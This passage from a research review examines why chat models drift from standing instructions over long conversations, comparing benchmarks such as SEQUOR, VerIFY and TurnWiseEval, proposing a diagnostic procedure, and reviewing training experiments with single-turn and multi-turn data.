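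ComplexIF's fixed histories would keep this effect constant, since a model's own lapses never enter them. But GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies, and the developers checked only that one of up to eight final replies could satisfy every constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 31.5% of the tasks when tested, so some of its replies in the histories probably break constraints.

The requests also differ. ComplexIF's users develop one piece of work, often by asking for another revision of the same poem or plan, and a draft that follows the constraint makes it easier for the next one to follow it too. *SEQUOR*'s questions don't depend on earlier answers, so the model has to apply the constraint to new material each time. Both studies tested one model, GPT-oss-120B. It lost 35.5 points in *SEQUOR*'s Single regime, while Xu and colleagues saw no consistent decline within models,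 so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference in results.

The most promising explanation is whether the earlier replies are fixed or written by the model itself, with length second. Someone could test this directly by running *SEQUOR*'s scripts with fixed compliant replies, or by letting models write their own earlier turns in ComplexIF.

### Falling attention to early text

At each step, a transformer, the kind of network behind current chat models, combines information from earlier tokens using attention weights that add up to 1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* that models drift from an instruction because its share of the attention weight shrinks.

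They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, and at each of eight rounds asked a question that tested whether the second copy still obeyed its own prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted noticeably within those eight rounds. They then tracked the attention share of the system prompt,

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \in \text{prompt}} \alpha_{t,i},$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the model writes token $t$. In the attention head they plotted, from the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share stayed almost level within a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Simple dilution by a growing number of tokens would have produced a smooth decline instead.

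The researchers call this a co-occurrence. They then intervened with split-softmax, which replaces the share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ lies between 0 and 1, and scales the other weights down to match. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. LLaMA2-chat-70B then followed its prompt better, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell as the intervention grew stronger. Repeating the system prompt also helped, especially in later turns.

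These gains don't establish that falling attention caused the drift. Extra weight on an instruction could overcome a bad example in the history just as well as it could make up for distance. In VerIFY, a related intervention raised Gemma2 27B's average compliance after a planted lapse from 46% to 83% but lowered Gemma 7B's from 57% to 41%.

The same study hints at another cause. The tested chatbot gradually took on its partner's instruction, which it had never seen. An instruction to be joyful, for example, could only have reached it through the partner's messages. Li, Liu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that drift is fundamentally due to training models on text continuation or single rounds and then using them in open-ended dialogue. They didn't vary the training, so their experiments don't test this single-turn explanation.

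### Imitation of earlier lapses

VerIFY tests whether models imitate earlier replies by changing those replies. Each conversation opens with an instruction, continues with questions and answers from an existing collection, and ends with a new question for the model. Robinette and colleagues left the earlier answers unaltered, edited them all to follow the instruction, or edited them all to break it. The figures below show the percentage compliance on the last question of 50-turn conversations.

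| Model | Compliant history | Unaltered history | Non-compliant history | Non-compliant, instruction in every user message | Compliant, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62.9 | 34.6 | 13.6 | 11.2 | 57.1 |
| Gemma2 27B | 63.6 | 56.1 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 37.9 | 11.8 | 21.8 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.5 | 49.3 | 16.1 | 31.4 | 59.3 |

For Llama 3 70B, the difference between good and bad examples is 61 points. Distance matters much less when the examples are good. From 10 to 50 turns, the model's compliance fell from 83% to 78% with good examples and from 59% to 16% with bad ones. The fourth column of figures is the strongest evidence against attention as the only cause. In that test, the instruction was in the message the model was answering, but Llama 3 70B still broke it more than two-thirds of the time after 49 bad examples.

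In the last column, with no instruction anywhere, Llama 3 70B followed the pattern of the earlier replies in 59% of cases. When the earlier replies are fixed and compliant, a high score may therefore reflect copying more than memory of the instruction.

Forty-nine violations in a row are an extreme case, and a user would probably have complained much sooner. Robinette and colleagues also planted a single bad reply five turns before the end of an otherwise compliant 50-turn conversation and let the model write the replies between it and the final turn. Llama 3 70B evidently recovered from the lapse, scoring 76%, almost the same as in a fully compliant history, but Gemma2 27B scored 32%, half its usual score.

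The results for Gemma2 27B also complicate the explanation that models lapse because they imitate their earlier bad replies. Correcting those replies in the conversation history raised compliance only to 40%, while repeating the instruction after each lapse raised it to 76%.

All four models are old and small by current standards, and 50 turns of VerIFY contain under 5,000 tokens, compared with about 41,000 in an average *SEQUOR* Single conversation. *SEQUOR*'s newer models could follow a new constraint at turn 41 even after 40 replies written without it. Those replies came before the instruction, so they weren't examples of the model disobeying it. A new instruction probably outweighs the pattern of earlier replies at first, then loses influence to that pattern as the conversation continues. If so, distance from the instruction and imitation of earlier replies act together to make the model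 lose the constraint.

### Several constraints at once

A model can fail more often when a task has more constraints, even if it forgets none of them. In ComplexIF, models on average passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. The share of individual constraints they satisfied stayed between 33% and 40%, so each constraint was about equally hard, but the model had more chances to miss one.

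If constraints failed independently, a model that satisfies each with probability $q$ would satisfy all $k$ with probability $q^k$. Xu and colleagues found that every model did better than this, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 with three. They attribute the difference to tasks in which every constraint is hard to satisfy, which makes failures occur together.

The same arithmetic can account for most of the contrast between *SEQUOR*'s regimes without assuming that models have special difficulty with accumulating constraints. Suppose accuracy on one constraint falls from an assumed 90% to 64%, a drop of 26 points. Accuracy on three independent constraints together would then fall from 73% to 26%, a drop of 47 points, which is more than the 38 that *SEQUOR* reports for Tuples. Going from one constraint at turn 1 to three at turn 50 would lower accuracy from 90% to 26%, a drop of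 64 points, which is almost exactly the average for Add.

Once the Add conversations had three active constraints, they scored lower than the Tuples conversations, which also had three. *SEQUOR* suggests that models have trouble retaining earlier constraints or combining them with new ones. Models may also be imitating their own earlier replies, since two of the three constraints in an Add conversation arrive after the model has written replies without them.

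Extra reasoning before the reply helps with constraints that need planning. Qwen3.5 27B scored 37.6% on ComplexIF's verifiable tasks with its thinking mode on, up from 22.3% with it off, but used roughly eight times as many tokens. Xu and colleagues think that the model uses the extra tokens to plan around the constraints and check them. Planning and checking would also help with a difficult constraint in the latest message, so the gain is only weak evidence that the model had lost an earlier one.

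### Attachment to earlier answers

A model may also repeat content from an earlier answer after the requirements have changed. Suppose the heat pump user asks for a description of a heating system, then says "from now on, no brand names, and add a sentence on cost". A model with this problem adds the sentence but leaves the brand names in. This differs from imitation, which concerns the form of the model's replies and can carry over to a completely new question. RLSTA, a reinforcement learning method, trains models not to repeat earlier content that no longer meets the requirements.

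Attachment is an unlikely explanation for *SEQUOR*'s decline, because its questions don't build on earlier answers. ComplexIF is a better test for attachment, because its later constraints often apply to a text that the assistant has already drafted. An attached model should break these constraints more often than those from the opening turn, but Xu and colleagues found no such difference. Attachment could make a model break recent constraints while fading memory makes it break old ones, but the two effects would cancel out only by coincidence.

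### What changes when the active constraints are restated

If a model follows a constraint as soon as someone restates it, the model could already satisfy it but had failed to find it or give it enough weight. In *GraphIF*, Li, Lin and colleagues automate the restating without any training. A language model first goes through the conversation step by step and labels how the current request relates to earlier turns, for example that turn 1 imposes a rule on every reply. The system turns these labels into a written reminder that contains the relevant earlier turns and what they require. The model then uses the reminder to rewrite its first answer.

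The test used conversations of more than 20 turns, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The figures are the percentages of replies that satisfied every constraint.

| Test set and model | Ordinary reply | Relevant turns, no explanation | Full reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Eval*, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 63.5 | 77.0 |
| MT-Eval*, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5 | 63.3 | 80.4 |
| StructFlowBench*, Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 31.0 | 69.3 |
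| StructFlowBench*, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 | 44.1 | 70.3 |

These gains combine the effects of restating the constraints and giving the model a second attempt, and no condition had the model rewrite its reply without help. The middle column is a partial substitute because it keeps the relevant earlier turns but removes the explanation of how they bear on the request. Including that explanation added another 13 to 38 points, so the second attempt is unlikely to account for the whole gain. The reminder also clarifies references such as "the story" or "that list", which must account for part of the gain.

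An incorrect reminder can be worse than none. When the system had to identify all the relations in one pass, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MT-Eval* fell to 21.7%, less than half its score without a reminder. The benefit of reminders was also smaller for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which started at 75.7% and gained 6.5 points.

VerIFY isolates the effect of restating an instruction more cleanly, because the model answers only once. In unaltered 50-turn histories, putting the instruction in every user message raised Llama 3 70B's compliance from 49% to 61% and Gemma 7B's from 35% to 36%. Restating an instruction is a useful test, but a small gain doesn't prove the model can't satisfy the constraint, because the bad examples in its history may still outweigh the reminder.

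### A diagnostic procedure

These results suggest comparisons that anyone can run on a finished model. The user should state the constraint as a standing instruction, and it should be one that a program can check and that the model wouldn't satisfy by default. In the heat pump conversation, the target might be the question about noise in turn 4, where the 80-word limit still applies.

1. Confirm that the instruction is still in the text that the model receives at the target turn. If the software has cut it or summarised it away, the remaining steps test the wrong thing.
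2. Put the constraint and the target question in one message with no history. This gives a ceiling.
3. State the constraint in turn 1 and let the model write every reply. Score each turn and each conversation.
4. Take those same conversations and repair only the replies that broke the constraint, for instance by trimming long answers to 80 words. Run them once with the instruction and once without it, to see how much the model merely copies.
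5. Start from a compliant history and plant one lapse, then several.
6. Return to the model's own histories and restate the constraint in the latest message.
7. Vary the number of turns and the amount of text separately, by using short and long filler answers.
8. Repeat with two and three constraints, scoring each one separately as well as all together.
9. Compare a request to revise an earlier answer with a new question under the same constraint.

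Steps 2 to 4 allow a simple breakdown of the loss:

$$a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{own}} = (a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{repaired}}) + (a_{\text{repaired}} - a_{\text{own}}).$$

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 92% with no history, 85% with a repaired history and 60% with its own. Of the 32 points lost, 25 are due to lapses in its own replies, and 7 remain lost after those lapses are repaired. The difference between the no-history and repaired-history scores can be negative, because good examples sometimes help more than the history hurts.

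| Pattern of results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The model often fails even with no history | The constraint is too hard for it |
| Accuracy falls sharply at turn 2 and then stays level, even with little text in between | The model treats the instruction as one-off |
| Accuracy falls with the amount of text, even in repaired histories, and restating restores it | Weak use of early text |
| Repaired histories restore accuracy and planted lapses lower it | Imitation of lapses |
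| Each constraint holds up separately, but replies seldom satisfy all of them | Several constraints at once |
| New questions go well and revisions fail | Attachment to earlier answers |

Real models will often show a mixture of these patterns. Single-turn bias most directly predicts the pattern in the second row, since a rule of following only the latest message would take effect at once and have no reason to grow stronger by turn 50. That rule alone doesn't explain the steady decline reported in *SEQUOR*. A weaker habit of favouring the latest message could still start such a decline by making a first lapse likely, which the model then imitates. Even a perfect match with the second row wouldn't show that the training data caused the behaviour.

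Replies within a conversation aren't independent, so the sample size is the number of conversations. With 200 conversations in each condition, as in *SEQUOR*, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is at most about 10 percentage points, and using the same scripts in both will usually reduce it. The evaluator also needs to test separately whether the model stops following an instruction when the user withdraws it, because a model that never stopped would do very well on all nine steps.

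## Training experiments that test whether single-turn data is to blame

An experimenter can test whether single-turn data make a model lose constraints by training two copies of the same model, one on multi-turn conversations and one on single-turn examples, and comparing how often each keeps a constraint in later turns. Everything else about the training has to match.

It is hard to test whether single-turn data is to blame, because removing turns changes other things too. If an experimenter cuts four-turn conversations down to their first turn, three-quarters of the replies disappear and the model gets less practice overall. Adding new single-turn examples would restore the amount of data but bring in different subjects. Splitting each conversation into separate pairs keeps every reply, but a follow-up such as "does it work in freezing weather?" is unclear without the question before it.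 A chat model has usually been trained on some conversations already, so training it further on single-turn data tests whether it can lose the habit of keeping constraints, not whether it would have acquired that habit. The experiment also has to measure compliance with lasting constraints, since a general quality score can rise for many other reasons.

Published experiments meet some of these conditions, but the better-controlled ones measure something other than lasting constraints.

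### Thirty dialogues added to a thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, wanted to show that a strong pretrained model needs very little fine-tuning. They trained the largest version of LLaMA, an early model from Meta, on 1,000 single-turn examples, then held ten live conversations with it and labelled each reply as a fail, a pass or excellent. The model often referred correctly to earlier turns, although its fine-tuning data contained no conversations. But in six of the ten conversations, it failed to follow a request within the first three exchanges.

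They then retrained from the pretrained model on the same 1,000 examples plus 30 dialogues. They had written ten of the dialogues themselves and adapted the other 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In ten new conversations based on the same prompts, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Comparing whole conversations, they judged the new model significantly better in seven and tied in three.

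Ten conversations are enough to detect an improvement this large, but too few to measure its size. If the two models were equally good, all seven untied comparisons would favour the same model only about 1.6% of the time. But six early failures in ten conversations are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%, and the 42 turns add less information than 42 independent turns would, because failures tend to cluster within a conversation. In a live test, the tester also chooses each follow-up after reading the last answer, so the two models faced different conversations. A tester who knows which model is which may unintentionally favour one.

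The experiment had no control model trained on 30 extra single-turn examples. Such a model probably wouldn't have improved as much, because Zhou and colleagues also found that training a smaller model on up to 16 times as much single-turn data didn't improve its replies. The dialogues therefore probably helped because they had multiple turns.

However, the skill they taught was general conversation. In the exchange printed in the paper, the user asks for an essay, a title for it and a summary of it. Each request needs only one reply, and the user never sets a rule for the whole conversation. The original model's result also counts against a strong version of the single-turn explanation, since 27 of its 42 replies were acceptable after training only on isolated pairs.

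### Conversations cut to their first turn

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of turn structure in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced MT-Bench. They made the Vicuna models by fine-tuning LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations. They trained one 7-billion-parameter version on 257,000 sequences averaging 2.9 turns and another on the same number of sequences cut to one turn, holding batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the data constant. The single-turn model scored 6.04 out of 10 on MT-Bench and the multi-turn model scored 6.00.

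At face value, the later turns added nothing, even though they doubled the training data from 184 million to 370 million tokens. The model did learn something from the extra tokens, since its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, rose from 44.1 to 47.1.

MT-Bench may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. Its score averages the first and second turns of 80 conversations, so a loss on first turns could hide a gain on second turns. A third Vicuna, trained on only 3,000 selected conversations, scored 5.95, just 0.05 points below the Vicuna trained on 77 times as many tokens. The benchmark is therefore unlikely to detect a subtler change in the data.

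The single-turn set also appears to include requests from the middle of conversations, without their history. Zheng and colleagues started from 125,000 conversations and split the long ones into segments, yet the single-turn set has 257,000 examples, so it apparently includes the first turn of each later segment. Training on such requests should, if anything, have made the model worse at conversation.

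In *Parrot*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with a more demanding benchmark and did find a difference. Their 40,000 training conversations average 8.7 turns. A model trained to imitate real users wrote the follow-up questions, and ChatGPT wrote the answers. The researchers trained one model on the whole conversations and others on versions cut to five, three or one turn. For the evaluation, they extended each MT-Bench conversation to eight turns, asking annotators to use pronouns and omit details so that the model would need the earlier turns.

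| Turns kept in training | MT-Bench (2 turns) | MT-Bench++ (8 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.59 | 5.90 |
| Up to 3 | 6.49 | 6.14 |
| Up to 5 | 6.66 | 6.32 |
| All | 6.81 | 6.56 |

Each increase in the length of the training conversations raised the eight-turn score, by 0.66 points in total, while the two-turn score rose by only 0.22. Some of the gain may come from volume, because the uncut data contain almost nine times as many replies as the one-turn data. But greater volume should also have helped on the two-turn test, where the gain was much smaller, so turn structure probably matters for following a long conversation.

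Keeping a constraint across a conversation is a further step. The annotators' questions are full of phrases like "these drugs" and "this law", which show that the question depends on earlier turns. The question about noise in turn 4 of the heat pump conversation contains no reminder of the 80-word limit, so a model could become very good at working out what "this law" refers to and still exceed the limit.

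### A sharp drop on the second turn

The most striking figures against single-turn data come from *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, a study of whether examples in a prompt can replace fine-tuning. For comparison, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on single-turn data and reported their scores on the two turns of MT-Bench separately.

| Llama 2 70B | First turn | Second turn |
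|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no examples | 4.05 | 2.88 |
| Pretrained model, three examples in the prompt | 6.45 | 4.91 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca data | 6.64 | 3.03 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA data | 5.85 | 3.50 |
| Meta's own chat model | 6.65 | 5.98 |

The Alpaca-tuned model matched Meta's chat model on the first turn but scored half as high on the second. Meta also used reinforcement learning and other data to train its model, so turn structure is only one of many differences between them.

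The pretrained model with three examples is a better comparison because it has the same weights as the Alpaca-tuned model had before tuning. It scored almost two points higher on the second turn. This suggests that single-turn training weakened an ability the pretrained model already had, as the single-turn explanation predicts. But the three examples are question-and-answer pairs in sequence, so the prompt resembles a multi-turn conversation. Huang and colleagues also had no model fine-tuned on a matched set of conversations, so they could not tell whether the drop comes from the lack of later turns or from something else about the Alpaca data and how they trained on it.

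Comparisons of finished models can also provide evidence against blaming single-turn data. In the unaided GraphIF tests, a model tuned on Tulu, which is 95.5% single-turn, did better than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though the models differ in much besides turn structure.

### A benchmark that compares a model with itself

Graf and colleagues built their benchmark, TurnWiseEval, to separate skill at conversation from skill at the task. Each test conversation ends with a request from AlpacaEval, a set of single-turn requests. A language model wrote up to seven related requests to precede it, and GPT-4 answered them. In one example, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport and then asks the model to describe the final seconds of a championship game as a commentator.

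The last request in each conversation makes sense alone, so the same model can answer it with and without the earlier turns. GPT-4.1 judges which reply is better. The TurnWise-Self score is the percentage of comparisons that the reply with the earlier turns wins, so 50 means the earlier turns made no difference on balance. TurnWise-Absolute instead compares that reply with GPT-4's answer to the request alone, and corrects for length.

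Nine of the ten models tested scored below 50 on TurnWise-Self, which means they did worse with the earlier turns than without them. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2, GPT-5.2 scored 47.6 and Olmo 3 7B scored 38.9. Only Qwen 3 8B scored above 50, at 53.2.

A model that ignored the history would give much the same reply in both conditions and score about 50, which is higher than GPT-5 Chat's score. A score of 40 means that the earlier turns affected the reply and made it worse. TurnWise-Self therefore can't detect the habit of answering only the latest message, so these scores aren't evidence of single-turn bias.

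Some of the shortfall may also come from differences in answer length. TurnWise-Self does not correct for length, and Zheng and colleagues found that judge models can favour longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. A model could therefore lose comparisons just because it writes shorter answers in the middle of a conversation.

### What multi-turn data did for Olmo 3

Graf and colleagues built their training data, TurnWiseData, by putting paraphrases or related questions written by GPT-4.1 before real opening requests from WildChat. Olmo 3's preference data used the same shortcut. Some training sets also included self-talk, in which a language model plays the user and amends an earlier instruction, asks for clarification or follows up on the last answer.

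Every run started from the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B. The SFT runs continued training that model on the new conversations alone. The DPO runs used Olmo 3's usual preference data plus added pairs in which a strong model's reply was marked as better than a weak model's.

| Training | TurnWise-Self | TurnWise-Absolute | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT model | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
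| SFT, 10,000 TurnWiseData | 42.9 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT, 10,000 mixed with self-talk | 41.9 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| SFT, 20,000 mixed with self-talk | 42.7 | 22.2 | 24.8 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| DPO, no multi-turn data | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO, 10,000 TurnWiseData | 41.2 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO, 10,000 mixed with self-talk | 40.9 | 38.7 | 44.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
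| DPO, 20,000 mixed with self-talk | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

SFT with 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations more than doubled the TurnWise-Absolute score, while the single-turn AlpacaEval score rose by only about a point. The model's scores still fell as conversations grew longer, but less steeply. The gains also held when Graf and colleagues replaced GPT-4's answers in the test histories with weaker ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they did not simply come from having good earlier answers to draw on.

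SFT lowered IFEval scores by 4.6 to 8.5 points and MMLU scores by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Under DPO, both scores stayed within about a point of the baseline. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT depends more than DPO on the quality of the model that wrote the examples, and they recommend either using DPO or having a stronger model write the examples.

The loss on IFEval matters when using such data to stop models from forgetting constraints, because the SFT models became better at conversation but worse at obeying a constraint in the current message. If such a model broke a word limit in turn 4, it might have failed to follow the limit rather than forgotten it.

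These rows don't yet isolate the effect of turn structure, because they compare extra training data with none.

### The same data cut to one turn

To find out how much the later turns contributed, Graf and colleagues cut each of the 10,000 conversations in the mixed set to at most one, two or four user turns and repeated the training.

| Extra training data | SFT, Self | SFT, Absolute | DPO, Self | DPO, Absolute |
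|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| 1 turn | 40.2 | 16.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| Up to 2 turns | 43.5 | 20.7 | 41.6 | 38.1 |
| Up to 4 turns | 41.8 | 21.3 | 42.9 | 39.3 |
| Up to 8 turns | 41.9 | 20.7 | 40.9 | 38.7 |

SFT on conversations of up to eight turns raised the TurnWise-Self score by 11.8 points, and SFT on the same data cut to one turn raised it by 10.1, so about 86% of the gain didn't require later turns. That share was about two-thirds for TurnWise-Absolute under SFT (6.9 of 10.7 points) and for TurnWise-Self under DPO (3.9 of 5.9). TurnWise-Absolute hardly changed under DPO.

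Graf and colleagues conclude that extra chat data can't explain all of the improvement. The best support is in the SFT column for TurnWise-Absolute, where all three multi-turn versions beat the one-turn version by about 4 points. That gap is roughly the margin of error for a single comparison if the benchmark uses all 805 AlpacaEval requests. The other differences are mostly smaller than their margins, and each score comes from a single evaluation run.

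Conversations of up to eight turns also have more replies to learn from than the same conversations cut to one turn, so even the remaining gain may not be due to turn structure. However, eight turns worked no better than two, which weakens the case that the extra replies caused the gain. Perhaps one earlier exchange is enough to teach a model how to handle conversation history, or perhaps the differences between the versions are noise.

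Shortening the conversations may also have changed their content. In TurnWiseData, the real user's request comes last, so keeping only the opening turn would leave a request that GPT-4.1 wrote.

With DPO, the TurnWise-Absolute score was practically the same whether the training data had one turn or up to eight. Graf and colleagues report the gap between this score and AlpacaEval as a measure of what a model loses in conversation, and that gap was 11.5 points with the one-turn data and 6.2 with up to eight turns. The gap was smaller because the AlpacaEval score was lower, at 44.9 instead of 50.1, so it is not evidence that the later turns helped.

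SFT on the conversations cut to one turn lowered IFEval to 73.0 and MMLU to 59.7, about as much as SFT on the full conversations did, or more. The later turns evidently did not cause these losses.

### Matched comparisons on other tasks

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, matched the number of examples more carefully in experiments on tool use, where models call outside programs. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on about 700 single-turn examples and another on about 700 multi-turn examples, with identical settings. On a multi-turn test of tool use, the model scored 22.7 before this training, 20.2 after single-turn training and 15.9 after multi-turn training.

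The multi-turn data made the model worse at multi-turn tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over the steps of a recorded interaction, making the later steps poor examples. They later got better results from more carefully selected multi-turn data. The comparison is flawed, because they removed the easiest single-turn examples but used the multi-turn ones as released, and only the single-turn model had to write out its reasoning in a set format to earn a reward. Small changes elsewhere can also outweigh an effect of this size. Adding a few instructions to the system prompt raised the same model's multi-turn score from 22.9 to 37.5 without any training.

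*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports similarly disappointing results on reasoning problems. Qwen2.5-3B performed about equally well over eight turns after single-turn or multi-turn training, and the multi-turn version did worse when given only one turn. Neither study tests standing instructions, but both give good reason to doubt that adding turns to the training will help by itself.

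### An experiment on lasting constraints

*StateWise* contains the closest existing test. Llama-3.1-8B satisfied 79.9% of active constraints before training, 84.7% after training on single-turn constraints, and 87.8% after training on conversations with changing constraints, although the two training sets differ in more than turn structure. If single-turn examples taught models to drop earlier instructions, training on them should have lowered the score.

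A cleaner experiment would start from a pretrained model and a set of conversations in which turn 1 sets a standing instruction, the later requests make sense on their own, and every recorded reply obeys the instruction. The experimenter would then train three copies of the model on the same replies and vary only the text that precedes them.

| Version | Text before each reply |
|---|---|
| Separate | The current request only, with the constraint restated in it |
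| Restated | The whole conversation, with the constraint restated in every request |
| Stated once | The whole conversation, with the constraint in turn 1 only |

The same tokens count toward the loss in all three versions, so none has an advantage in volume. The separate version has to restate the constraint, because otherwise the model would learn to write 80-word answers without being asked. The restated version gives practice with long inputs but never requires the model to use earlier turns. It tests the possibility, raised by *DIAL*, that any earlier turns will help, even irrelevant ones.

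The test would use new kinds of constraint that a program can check, each stated once at the start of a conversation. With 800 test conversations per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be at most about 5 percentage points. The experimenter should also repeat each training run a few times, since two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

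If the separate version drops the constraint at turn 2 and the stated-once version keeps it, turn structure matters, and the restated version would help to explain why. If the restated version also keeps the constraint, ordinary practice with conversations is enough. If it fails like the separate version, the model needs examples in which an instruction has to carry over. If all three versions do equally well, the missing turns are not the problem, and imitation of earlier lapses or weak use of early text becomes the better explanation.

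A difference between the versions wouldn't show whether single-turn data cause the failure or merely leave it uncorrected. The experimenter also needs to measure how well the pretrained model keeps constraints when its prompt contains a few example exchanges, as in the tests by Huang and colleagues. If the separate version does worse than the pretrained model, single-turn training has made the model worse at keeping constraints. If it does equally well and the stated-once version does better, multi-turn data correct a weakness the pretrained model already had.

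A fourth version would be worth adding, with 4.5% of its examples drawn from the stated-once conversations and the rest from the separate pairs, to match Tulu's share of multi-turn examples. The 30 dialogues that greatly improved LIMA made up only 3% of its examples, so a small share might be enough. The first training stage in *StateWise* used 9,200 examples and took about an hour on two GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model, so three runs of each version at that scale would probably take a day or two.

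## Building conversations in which an instruction stays in force

To train a model to keep constraints, developers need conversations in which a user sets a rule once and the later replies obey it. Chat logs are hard to use for this because users seldom say how long an instruction should last, and the recorded replies may ignore it. Developers can instead use language models to write the conversations. They have to choose the constraints, including some that expire, decide when each one starts and stops, write later user messages that don't repeat it, obtain replies, and check that they comply.

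### Choosing the constraints

A constraint used in these conversations has to still apply when the subject changes. "Under 80 words" applies to any question, but "mention the warranty" stops making sense once the user asks about the weather. The model should also be likely to break the constraint when it hasn't been told to follow it, and a program or judge model must be able to check whether a reply complies. *SEQUOR* filters constraints for these last two requirements, and the same filters would suit training data.

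Real system prompts contain many standing instructions, and Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used these as constraints in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*. They collected prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract the rules that a reply can clearly pass or fail. This standard includes an instruction to respond only in English but excludes one to be humorous. One of their 1,850 training prompts is for a duck in Baltimore's harbour that may answer only in quacks and actions. That rule can apply to any topic, and no model would follow it by accident.

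Claude then wrote user messages for each prompt, some that fit the rules and some that conflict with them, such as a demand that the duck speak English. The right response to a conflicting message depends on who set the rule. A developer's rule outranks a user's message, so the duck should keep quacking, but if the user had set the rule, the same demand would withdraw it. A model trained only on conflicts with developers' rules could learn to keep following a user's rule after the user has changed their mind.

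### Scheduling the changes

Before writing any text, the builder can list the constraints that are active at each turn. The builder then uses this list for reminders to the model that writes the replies and for the conditions that the verifier checks.

Constraints should appear at different turns. If they always appear in turn 1, the rule "obey the first message" fits the data as well as "obey every active instruction", and the model may learn the narrower rule. Some constraints should also change or end partway through, as they do in *StateWise*'s training conversations.

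Keeping the number of simultaneous constraints small is sensible. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the prompt of a text adventure game, and the pass rate of every model they tested fell towards zero as the number of rules increased. Those models are old now, but whichever model a builder uses, it can't supply examples of following more rules than it can satisfy.

### Writing the user's side

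The user's later messages must not repeat or hint at the constraint. If the user writes "and keep it short again" in turn 4, the model can comply by reading only that message. Dataset builders have three main ways to write these messages, but most of the published results for these methods don't measure constraint adherence.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistentChat*, planned each conversation before generating it. They defined nine kinds of intent, such as solving a problem or learning a subject, and gave each kind at least one path to follow, for instance from diagnosing a problem to improving the solution. For each conversation, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct wrote all six to eight user messages in one pass and then all the replies in another. The dataset has about 15,000 conversations.

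They fine-tuned pretrained models on this set and on samples of about the same size from other sets. The scores below are out of 10.

| Training data | User's side | Consistency, Qwen-2.5-7B | Refinement, Qwen-2.5-7B | Consistency, Llama-3.1-8B | Refinement, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConsistentChat | Model, from a plan | 7.32 | 7.26 | 6.93 | 6.96 |
| ShareGPT | Real users | 7.10 | 6.83 | 6.52 | 6.20 |
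| ChatAlpaca | Model talking to itself | 6.66 | 6.73 | 6.64 | 6.43 |
| UltraChat | Model talking to itself | 7.01 | 5.45 | 6.67 | 5.41 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Real users | 6.09 | 4.49 | 5.48 | 5.06 |

For the consistency score, the judge models rated a reply's flow, coherence and adherence to the main topic, so a reply could exceed a word limit and still get full marks.

Refinement, a task from MT-Eval, comes closer to testing lasting constraints. The user adds requirements to a piece of work over six turns, then does the same with a second piece. But the score appears to depend more on the number of requirements than on memory. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 8.75 to 6.08 over the first six turns, then recovered to 8.40 at turn 7, when the second piece began with the whole history still in context. For Qwen, ConsistentChat's lead over ShareGPT was larger in the single-turn version of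 the task (0.78 points) than in the multi-turn version (0.43). For Llama, the leads were similar (0.71 and 0.76). Training on ConsistentChat evidently helped the models follow detailed instructions, but these scores are little evidence that it also helped them remember those instructions.

Nor do they isolate the value of planning. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct wrote ConsistentChat's replies and also judged Refinement, whereas the much weaker GPT-3.5-turbo wrote ChatAlpaca's.

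Chen and colleagues generated all the replies in one pass so that each could take account of later questions. This is a drawback for standing instructions. If the user drops a word limit in turn 5, a model given this information before it writes turn 4 may start to relax the limit early. The training data would then include replies based on information that no assistant has in a real conversation. Planning the user's messages in advance does not cause this problem, so a builder can keep the plan and write the replies one at a time.

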